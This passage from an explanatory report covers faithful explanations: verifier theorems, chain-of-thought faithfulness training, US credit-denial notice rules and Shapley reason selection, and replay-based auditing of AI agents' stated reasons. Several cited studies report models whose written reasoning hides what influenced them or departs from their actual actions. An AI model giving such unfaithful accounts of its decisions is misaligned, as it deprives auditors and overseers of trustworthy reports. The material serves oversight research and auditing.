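The method also comes with a theorem. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the highest error rate for either of two classes when Merlin picks the features, and $\epsilon_s$ the highest rate at which Morgana gets Arthur to choose the wrong class. Take a random input and Merlin's features for it, then draw another input that has the same features. The probability that both belong to the same class is at least

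$$1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

This probability resembles the δ of a δ-sufficient reason, except that the features must determine the true class instead of the model's output. $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, and $\alpha$ compares how successful Morgana and Merlin are at finding convincing features. If both error rates are 5 per cent and the other three quantities are 1, the probability is guaranteed to be at least 90 per cent.

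The remaining quantity, $\kappa$, measures how far a set of features is spread across many data points in one class but concentrated in a few in the other. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, one class has six pictures of a different fish each and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures of a different fruit each and one picture of all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish gives no information about the class. Yet a fish can signal the first class in six of its seven pictures, and Morgana can exploit that signal in only one picture of the other class, so $\kappa$ is 6. With error rates of 5 per cent and the other quantities at 1, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 6 would lower the guarantee from 90 to 71 per cent.

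The two error rates can be measured on test data, but Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Concept Verifier* that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ generally cannot be determined from data. The guarantee therefore depends on two assumptions that nobody can fully check. In Wäldchen and colleagues' tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the guaranteed value stayed below the measured one, as it should if the assumptions hold. But the guaranteed value fell sharply when Merlin could show only a few pixels, so the guarantee was weakest for the shortest lists.

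Turan and colleagues also report that the method scales poorly to large images. In their version, a separate network first turns the image into a list of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana choose from that list. Such a list is easier to read, but it explains only the decision made from the concepts, not how the first network found them in the image.

### Rewarding language models for useful explanations

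Training can reward a language model's explanation for being true, even though the explanation has no mask. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards reasoning that lets an observer predict what the model would do with a different input. In the paper's main setting, the model answers each question with and without a hint, such as the user's own opinion. The observer, also a language model, reads the reasoning written with the hint and predicts the model's answer without the hint.

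If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, making up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The observer isn't trained with the model, so the two cannot develop a private code as a selector and predictor can.

One question was whether it was morally unacceptable for someone to eat the last donut when their husband had said he was saving it. The user thought the answer was no. Before training, the model also answered no. Its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified the answer only on moral grounds. After training, it reasoned that the answer should be yes, wrote that it would change its response to match the user's view, and answered no. The model was as easy to sway as before, but the user's influence was now explicit in its reasoning. Hase and Potts intend this,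 since they reward only the accuracy of the reasoning, not the quality of the reasons.

On a set of logic questions, the observer spotted 87 per cent of the hints that had changed the answer, up from 12 per cent, and raised false alarms in under 3 per cent of the other cases. The improvement extended to hints the model hadn't been trained on. Simply asking for faithful reasoning worked much less well, even when the request described the test. The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

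For more general changes, such as asking the same question about something else, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better explanations. Training also did little for hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. The score for these hints, which combines catching real influences with avoiding false alarms, rose from 53 to 57 per cent, compared with 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour of an answer. Training on either hints or the more general changes did not help with the other. Hase and Potts conclude that such training may need a wide variety of examples, so a model that has learned to report one kind of influence may still leave out others.

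## Do the short lists that credit law requires hold up?

Lenders in the United States were giving people short lists of reasons long before they used neural networks. Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that refuses someone credit to state its "principal reasons", or to tell the applicant how to ask for them. Lenders usually do this in a letter called an adverse action notice.

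The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for. According to the CFPB's official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*), the regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The figure of four is therefore only advice, and a lender with six principal reasons should give all six.

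The reasons can be brief. A notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's stay was too short, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But the lender has to give the real factor even if it seems odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

In one situation, the commentary requires what amounts to a sufficient reason. Some lenders automatically refuse anyone who has declared bankruptcy, whatever else is on the form, and they must then give the bankruptcy as the reason. For other scored decisions, the commentary leaves the lender to work out which reasons were principal.

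### Two acceptable methods, two lists

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

These two methods can themselves give different results. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 55.

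| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| Income | 12 | 22 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 4 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 26 | 55 | 69 |

If the notice gives two reasons, the first method picks length of residence and income, while the second picks payment history and income. Improving the factors on either list would not guarantee approval. An applicant who raised income and length of residence to the level of people who barely passed would have 47 points, still 8 short.

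### The guidance that remains

For a few years, the CFPB also had guidance on complex models. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the agency told lenders in a circular not to use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) reports that a second circular allowed lenders to rely on the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal ones.

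The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the act, the regulation and the commentary. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate.

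Bank supervisors have replaced older guidance too. In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its 2011 guidance on managing risks from models. The replacement excludes generative AI and AI agents (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*).

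In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI.) NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework fails to address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason.

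A lender that uses a neural network has a general duty to give accurate reasons, but the two example methods for choosing them don't quite fit its model. Both methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average. A scorecard has these scores because it adds up points for each factor, but a neural network doesn't score factors separately.

### From a model's output to a letter

Attribution methods can supply the missing scores. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for this in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe how it works:

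1. The lender groups related features into factors that make sense in a letter. For example, several measures of credit history can become one factor.
2. It chooses a reference, which is the profile of an applicant it would approve.
3. It calculates each factor's contribution to the predicted risk of default, as a Shapley value with the reference as the baseline.
4. It ranks the factors by contribution and gives the top few as the principal reasons.

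The choices in the first two steps can change which reasons the letter gives. Suppose three measures of credit history contribute 1.2 each, debts contribute 2 and income contributes 1.5, and their effects add up. If the lender ranks all five separately, the top two reasons are debts and income. If it groups the three measures, the top two are credit history, with 3.6, and debts, so income drops out.

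The choice of reference matters for the same reason the choice of average did in the scorecard. The contributions add up to the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and the reference, so changing the reference changes the difference being explained.

### Three measures, three winners

An auditor who wants to check such a letter has to choose a measure of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that the result can depend on which one they choose. The paper compares three measures. Sufficiency tests a list by keeping only its features, and comprehensiveness tests it by removing only those features. The third, *infidelity*, treats attribution scores as predictions of how far the model's output will fall when features change, and takes the average squared error of those predictions, so a lower score is better.

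Their example is a model with four on/off features, all present, and an output of 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three explanations score the features differently, and the two highest-scoring features in each form its list of reasons.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
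|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first, and any two measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features, 1 and 2, produces an output of just 1. That result supports the third explanation, because keeping only features 1 and 2 is the same as removing 3 and 4. The same run of the model is therefore evidence against one list and for another, depending on what each list is meant to show.

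Shanklin and colleagues then rewrite eight published measures in a common form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule $\ell$ determines which model responses count as support for the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging them. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness each use a single altered input, while other measures average over many.

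The eight measures differ only in these choices, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only about a definite claim, and a list of reasons alone doesn't specify one. On this view, an auditor should ask which claim the explanation makes in its setting instead of looking for one correct measure.

This fits what the theorems about sufficient and contrastive reasons imply, but the eight measures agree partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. They include only measures that run a fixed model on altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation has to describe the network's internal computation disagrees with them about what faithfulness means, and no measure based on that definition could appear in their table.

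### What the bank's procedure rewards

The Wells Fargo procedure doesn't include a test of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues show that its ranking implies one. Suppose a notice lists $k$ factors. Ranking notices by the average contribution of their factors gives the same order as ranking them by the correlation between two quantities:

$$\Delta = s(x) - s(x') \quad \text{and} \quad q = \frac{m}{k}.$$

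Both depend on a random group of factors. The altered input $x'$ is the applicant with the factors in that group set to the reference's values, and $m$ is the number of the notice's factors in the group. The score $s$ is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. So $\Delta$ is how far the risk falls, and $q$ is the share of the notice's factors that are in the group. A notice does well if the risk tends to fall further when more of its factors are replaced.

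The random draw is weighted towards very small and very large groups. With four factors, each single factor and each set of three is twice as likely to be drawn as each pair. So a two-reason notice is judged mostly on groups that its reader would never think about, and the group of exactly its two factors is drawn only one time in 22.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting largely justifies the choice of reference, if the lender uses someone close to the line between approval and refusal. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short. One of the commentary's two methods uses people who just passed. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. The legal support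 isn't conclusive, since the commentary's other method compares the applicant with all applicants.

They find no such justification for how the procedure treats factors that work together. Shapley values divide a joint effect among the factors involved, which avoids counting it twice. But a notice doesn't report how much each factor contributed, and nothing in the commentary indicates that shares of a joint effect should decide which factors to disclose.

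### Would fixing the listed problems help?

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of an applicant with four problems. Late payments raise the log-odds of default by 3, and recent credit checks by other lenders raise them by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise them by 4, but only when they occur together.

The procedure divides the 4 equally between the short history and the heavy credit use, so each gets 2. A two-reason notice therefore lists late payments and credit checks. But fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either of the listed problems. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

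Whether the notice is a true account of the decision depends on the lender's cut-off, which the example leaves out. The four problems add 9.5 in total. The lender might refuse anyone with more than 6, or it might be stricter and refuse anyone with more than 3.5.

| Cut-off | Are the two listed problems enough for a refusal? | Does fixing both listed problems lead to approval? | Does fixing credit use alone lead to approval? |
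|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3.5 | Yes | No | No |

With the cut-off at 6, someone with only the two listed problems would score 5.5 and be approved. The notice omits the short history and the heavy credit use, though each was necessary for the refusal. With the cut-off at 3.5, the two listed problems are sufficient for a refusal, but an applicant who fixes both still scores 4 and is refused again. The notice is the same at both cut-offs if the reference is the same, because the contributions don't depend on the cut-off.

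Ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help can't be the general alternative, as Shanklin and colleagues explain. If an applicant has two problems and either one is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero even though together they caused it. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question of joint effects open, and say that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking needs to explain why that ranking should decide what an applicant hears.

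Only data can show how often real notices go wrong in these ways. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, studied tools for explaining credit models with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They concluded that some tools gave reliable information about complex models but none was best for every purpose. The verifier tests described earlier were less favourable to LIME's lists for loan decisions, but they set a stricter standard than the commentary does because they let every unlisted feature take any value.

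### Europe and Colorado

European law comes closer to requiring contrastive reasons. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For the applicant with four problems, that explanation would include credit use, which the two-reason notice leaves out.

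Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and those for the first group of systems now start on December 2, 2027. Credit scoring is in that group, so this right will probably have little practical effect before then.

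Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required the principal reasons for adverse decisions about jobs and housing as well as loans. An amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Federal law still requires principal reasons for credit decisions, whatever the amended state law requires.

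Unlike a short list, a complete record of the data omits nothing, so it would let the applicant with the mistaken credit-use figure find the error. But it doesn't show which items mattered, so the list and the record work better together than either does alone.

### Who chooses the list

The argument for short lists is that applicants need to be able to use them. An applicant who gets three reasons can check three entries in a credit file and plan what to change. With twenty reasons, the important ones would be hard to pick out, and a lender could hide an embarrassing factor among them as easily as by leaving it out.

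The lender writes the notice and has interests of its own. Congress required these notices partly because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. This works only if lenders can't substitute a harmless reason for the real one. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that ambiguous methods let companies choose explanations that are hard to contest.

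A lender can do this without lying. In the scorecard example, a lender that doesn't want to tell people that length of residence counts against them can use the average of all applicants as the baseline, which removes that factor from the letter. The rule against omitting a principal reason doesn't clearly prevent this, because length of residence is a principal reason under one acceptable method and not under the other. A lender can similarly choose how to group factors. Most of the 4,845 possible lists of four from 20 factors would be indefensible, but several may be defensible.

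Requiring lenders to fix the method, the reference and the groups in advance would stop them from choosing the most convenient list for each applicant, but they could still adopt a method that usually hides a particular factor. An examiner with access to the model could check for this by regenerating the letters under each acceptable method and counting how often each factor appears. If length of residence appears in a third of the letters under one method and almost none under the lender's, the examiner could ask the lender about that difference.

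With little extra computation, lenders could also tell applicants whether changing a single factor would have led to approval. For each factor, the lender can replace the applicant's value with the reference's, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. With the cut-off at 6, four runs would show that changing either the credit history or the credit use alone would have been enough for approval, while changing only the late payments or only the credit checks would not.

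## What can an auditor conclude from the reasons an AI agent gives?

The inputs to an AI agent's decision are much harder to list than the fixed set of features in a loan application. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as search, email or a payment system. By the time it pays a refund, its context may hold the customer's request, company policies, dozens of tool results, notes from earlier sessions and its own earlier reasoning. Any of these could be a reason for its decision.

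The agent also wrote part of that input. It can record a wrong guess at step 5 as a fact and rely on it at step 30. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick to it, but much less so if told that the answer came from another model. If an auditor asks an agent why it kept to a plan, the agent may describe the plan's merits when part of the reason was that the plan was its own.

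Auditors often ask for reasons only after something has gone wrong. The agent then writes an explanation from the record of what it did, much as another model could.

### Between the reasoning and the action

If an agent reasons in writing before it acts, an auditor can compare the text with the action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) makes this comparison for language models playing Texas Hold'em poker against each other. In one version, the agent had to state its chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the resulting pot), a rule for combining the two, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

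When agents stated their decision in a fixed format, it almost always matched their move. The two differed in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program inferred the decision from free text, it reported mismatches of 26 per cent for Haiku and 22 per cent for Gemini, largely because it mistook moves the agents had considered and rejected for their decisions. Agreement was easy to achieve in the fixed format because the agent wrote its move soon after stating its decision.

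The larger gap was between the reasoning and the decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. By its own rule it should have raised, but it called, explaining that the hand had only marginal strength. Such mistakes accounted for a third of the 653 errors that Wang could classify. The others came from poor estimates of the chance of winning or were close decisions. When Haiku broke its own rule, it was more cautious than the rule 99.5 per cent of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these mistakes from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. They made up only 8 per cent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

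Under that rule, the two numbers are a sufficient reason to raise, so they can't explain a call. An auditor could work this out with simple arithmetic, but few real decisions come with such an exact rule.

An auditor can also change an agent's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the logic of the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let it continue. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92 per cent of general-knowledge questions and 96 per cent of science questions, but for only 20 per cent of maths questions. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming and still reached its original conclusion.

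Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater", but also notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. In those cases, the later steps may well have determined the answer. The exact percentages are doubtful because the setup describes 500 questions, but the results refer to 30 audited traces, too few to produce all three percentages.

The difference between maths and general knowledge is plausible, though, because a model can recall a fact without reasoning but may have to work out a sum. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied a task that, like a sum, may have to be worked out. An agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. It received messages that a file's lock had changed, but they didn't include the new state. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file without reasoning,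 and in about 2 per cent when it reasoned first.

The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the other history, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, even though the record showed that the file was locked. The effect was similar in a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, but nearly disappeared there when the lock had changed since the record last gave its state.

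This is good evidence that the reasoning as a whole influenced the action, but weaker evidence that any single reason in it did. When the researchers edited only the sentences that said whether the file was locked, the agent's action changed in just one pair. The action seemed to follow the agent's written plan, so "the file was unlocked" would have been a poor explanation for the action at that point.

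### Evidence the agent should not have used

A company may also want to know whether the agent was allowed to rely on a piece of evidence. If a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice, the agent may take her address from a current staff directory, but not from an old note or a stranger's message. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks of this kind, each with eight pieces of evidence that they could remove separately. They added one more statement and labelled its source as either trusted or untrusted, keeping the wording the same.

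Across five models, switching a statement's label from trusted to untrusted changed the action in 5.4 per cent of cases when the statement competed with the right action, and in 1.7 per cent when it supported that action. In the competing cases, the switch corrected 4.0 per cent of the actions and spoiled 1.2 per cent. The source label therefore had some effect on the models' actions, but not enough, because a competing statement labelled untrusted still raised their error rate to 9.5 per cent, from 6.7 per cent without the extra statement.

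A correct action can hide this kind of influence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B booked two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it booked four, and when they also removed the old preference, it booked two again. So the authorisation was necessary for the right answer only because the old preference was there. An auditor who saw two bags and the reason "the user authorised two" would have had no cause to investigate further.

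The same pattern of right, wrong and right again appeared in 2.4 per cent of 12,120 comparisons. That figure doesn't show how often the pattern occurs in deployed agents, because Liao and colleagues deliberately filled their tasks with conflicting evidence. They also tested single decisions, not long runs in which the agent's memory changes.

### Accounts of responsibility

Agents that work together may also have to say who was responsible for a result. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) put 800 agents into pairs. All the agents ran Llama-3.3-70B, but their prompts gave them different attitudes to risk. Each agent chose one of nine places to look for food, where larger rewards came with a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between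 itself and its partner.

The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had done the same task. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome when choosing tended less to claim credit and avoid blame, with a correlation of −0.25. For the agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues describe the agents' judgements of responsibility as largely decoupled from how they compromised, and warn against relying on such reports for oversight.

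The warning is reasonable, but this evidence about stated reasons is indirect, because the agents divided up responsibility and did not explain their choices. The link was also weak even in people. The agents' reports were not arbitrary, since agents, like people, took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice.

Asking an agent separately what it believes has similar problems. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether files were locked, without letting it reason. Its answers were nearly perfect when the last recorded state was still current, but worse than chance when that state was out of date. In grid-world tasks, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that changes in agents' reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in their preferred actions, but that inserting reasoning from other decisions did steer their actions. At least for these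 models, then, what an agent writes before acting seems more useful to an auditor than its answers to separate questions. These models are far from the strongest in use in late 2026.

### Replaying a decision

An auditor can test the claims in each list of reasons, so they don't have to decide how far to trust an agent's reasons in general. The test is *replay*, which means running a recorded decision again with part of its input changed.

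Rerunning the whole task is a poor way to test an agent's stated reasons. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the first action that a web-browsing agent had chosen and let it continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run in only 28 per cent of pairs, partly because it was now on a different page. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping everything before one decision unchanged, editing only what the model sees at that point, and comparing repeated samples of its next action. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) makes a small edit of this kind, deleting one of ten documents that a search returned.

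Replays also need a comparison in which nothing is changed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied 62 failed runs by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. The researchers restored the exact state before a randomly chosen step, repeated the agent's original action and let it continue. The agent succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. An auditor who had changed something at that step might have credited the change with a success that would have happened anyway.

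Suppose a shop's agent refuses a refund and gives three reasons: the delivery date, the refund policy and an earlier refund on the same order. An auditor could test the list in five steps.

1. Record everything the model saw when it made the decision, with the model's version and settings. Label the items in the record, and have the agent choose its reasons from those labels.
2. Replay the decision unchanged, to see how often the agent refuses again.
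3. Change the cited items, first one at a time and then together. If the agent still refuses after a much later delivery, the delivery date wasn't necessary. If it refuses even when all three items favour the customer, the list fails as a contrastive reason for the changes tried.
4. Keep only the cited items and replace the rest with plausible alternatives, such as other customers, messages and notes. If the agent keeps refusing, the three items are enough.
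5. Change the items that the agent didn't cite, both with the cited items in place and with one of them removed.

The second half of step 5 is meant to catch evidence like the old baggage preference, which had no visible effect until something else was missing. All replays should use a copy of the shop's systems so that no test pays out real money.

Editing a record is harder than editing a form because the items in a record refer to each other. If the auditor changes the delivery date but leaves the courier's email unchanged, the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the date. Randomness is a smaller problem. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to reuse the random numbers the agent drew when it chose its words, so that new draws don't change the output, but this works only if the system can recover those numbers.

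Asking another model to explain the decision is no substitute for replay. Canale and Soulis had 13 models pick the step where each failed run could be put right and propose a replacement action. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about the step, in 87 per cent of runs, but ranked only eighth for how much its replacements helped. (The differences between the models were too small for a reliable ranking.)

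### What the tests cost

In step 4, a list fails a replay if the decision changes. If it fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it survives $n$ independent replays is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

To rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs 59 replays without a failure. At that level of confidence, a list of reasons that passes is a δ-sufficient reason with δ = 0.95, for replacements drawn the way the auditor drew them. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent takes 299 replays without a failure.

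The calculation assumes the agent is consistent. If it repeats its decision only 90 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, even a perfect list of reasons would pass all 59 replays about once in 500 attempts. The auditor then has to compare the failure rates with and without the edits, which takes more runs.

Checking one list is cheap. At five seconds a run, 59 replays take about five minutes. Searching for the best list is another matter. The 18 client facts that Pawar and colleagues used can form 816 lists of three, and testing each of them 59 times takes

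$$816 \times 59 = 48{,}144 \text{ runs.}$$

This is a maximum, because the auditor can drop a list at its first failure. A list that fails half the time lasts only two replays on average. But testing so many lists produces false passes. If all 816 lists had a failure rate of exactly 5 per cent, about 40 would pass. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5 per cent, the auditor would need 190 replays per list.

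An agent's record can easily have 200 items, which form 1,313,400 possible lists of three. At five seconds a run, testing each list once would take 76 days, and testing each one 59 times would take 12 years. So an agent's own list is useful even if it is often wrong, because it gives the auditor one candidate to test instead of 1.3 million.

An auditor who only wants to find strong influences can test uncited items less precisely. An item that changes the decision at least half the time has at most a 1 in 32 chance of going unnoticed in five runs. If the agent cites three items out of 200, testing each of the other 197 five times takes 985 runs. Testing every pair of them five times takes 96,530 runs, so an auditor will usually have to leave most combinations untested.

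Some methods reduce the search. *Delta debugging*, which *SkillReducer* (2026) uses to shorten agents' instructions, splits the items into halves, tests whether either half is enough alone, and keeps discarding what it doesn't need. It can reach a list from which no item can be removed after far fewer tests, but it assumes that adding an item to a list that works never breaks it. The baggage case violates this assumption, because the agent stopped booking two bags when the old preference was restored to the record. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) instead trains a program to predict which recorded events are worth replaying. On unfamiliar kinds of run, the program reached a recall of 93 per cent with five picks per run. An auditor could replay those events first, but the program's prediction that an event is harmless doesn't prove that it is.

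### What a passed test supports

If the refund list passes, the auditor can say that the agent kept refusing when those three items stayed the same and other things changed in the ways tried, and that changing the three items changed the decision. The auditor can't infer the agent's motive from this behaviour. If the policy saves the shop money in every case tried, an agent that applies the policy because it is the policy could behave identically in every replay to one that refuses whenever refusing saves the shop money.

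The tests also provide no evidence about situations the auditor didn't try, such as customers who write in Polish if all the replacement customers wrote in English. An auditor who only wants to predict the agent's next few refusals may accept a list of reasons that fails some of these tests, since incomplete reasons can still help with prediction. Finding out how the network arrived at the refusal would require evidence from inside the network.

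### Auditing from outside

Customers and campaign groups usually can't replay decisions. They see only the decisions and the accompanying explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proved that this information can be of little use to an auditor. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in some region around a case. For the refund list, the region is every case with the same delivery date, policy and earlier refund, and the rule is that the agent refuses them all.

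To check the rule, an outside auditor needs other cases from the same region. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share of all cases that any explanation's region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With far fewer cases, any auditing method has at least a one in three chance of misjudging how often the explanations are wrong for some model and set of explanations. They also describe a method whose data requirement grows at about the same rate, so the minimum can't be much higher.

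If one case in 10,000 matches the refund list, an outsider would have to collect about 590,000 decisions to see 59 comparable ones. An explanation can cover a far smaller share of cases. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres and each explanation is a linear rule. With 20 features, an explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers less than one case in a billion. An agent's long record may match no other record unless its reasons refer to only a few common items.

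The theorem concerns estimates of how often a provider's explanations are wrong. If a provider makes an absolute claim, one counterexample still refutes it. The theorem also doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't come with a region. But for the general problem, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no alternative to giving the auditor more access to the model. Replay provides such access by letting the auditor create comparable cases instead of waiting for them, and 59 replays are enough however rare such cases are in real life.

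### Records that an auditor can use

Replay is possible only if someone saved the right record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build in this record-keeping from the start. It says an auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy.

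Ordinary logs often omit information an auditor needs. A log might show that an agent queried a database but not include the query or the result, so nobody could reconstruct what the agent saw. Another might show that the agent sent an email but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and a person had approved the second. If a log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't use it to determine whether the agent obeyed a rule that requires approval, even if it records many other events.

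The record also has to be safe from later editing, especially when the company under audit keeps it. Nian and colleagues recommend linking each entry to the one before it with a hash, a short code computed from the earlier entry's contents, so that an entry changed later no longer matches its stored hash. A digital signature then lets outsiders check the record without trusting the system that produced it. In their tests, a program that checked each tool call and wrote such records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

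So developers can't justify poor records by citing speed, though the evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they haven't yet fully audited a working system. They also propose an "Auditability Card", on which developers would disclose what their agent records, which policies an auditor can check, and what happens if logs go missing.

A full record may conflict with privacy law, which can require companies to keep as little personal data as possible. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and restricted access, but they haven't shown which methods leave enough for an audit. If the company deletes a customer's messages after 30 days, nobody can later replay the decision to test whether those messages affected the refund. The company also has to keep the version of the model that made the decision, because a newer version could pass or fail the same tests for different reasons.
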